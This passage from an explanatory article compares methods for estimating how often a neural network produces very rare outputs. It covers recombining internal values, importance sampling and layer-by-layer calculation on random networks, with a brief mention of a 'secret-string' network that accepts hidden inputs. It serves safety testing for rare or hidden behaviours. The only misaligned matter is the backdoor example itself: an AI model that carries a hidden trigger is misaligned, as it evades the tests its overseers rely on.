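The second approach extrapolates from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. One version splits the values for each input into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion without finding a real input that produces the output. However, the estimate assumes that the two parts are independent, and they may be dependent even though they are uncorrelated.

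Importance sampling did better in Wu and Hilton's tests, where the true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. But they first adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. This adjustment replaced estimates of 0 with nonzero values. Parulekar and Liu used the same benchmark without the adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). They found that importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method tended to overestimate them. For a safety test, an overestimate might be better than an estimate of 0.

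Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculated approximately how each layer of a network would transform the known distribution of inputs, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the calculation took about as much compute as running 5,695 random inputs. Its typical error was under 30% even for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. With the same compute, random sampling would miss an event that rare 99% of the time.

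The networks in that test had random weights, and extending the method to trained networks is an open problem. Wu and colleagues expect this to require information about how training produced the weights. If the method worked on trained networks with the same accuracy, it could easily show that the Avida network accepts billions of strings when only 36,171 replicate, but it would be too imprecise to show whether a secret-string network accepts 16 strings or 18.
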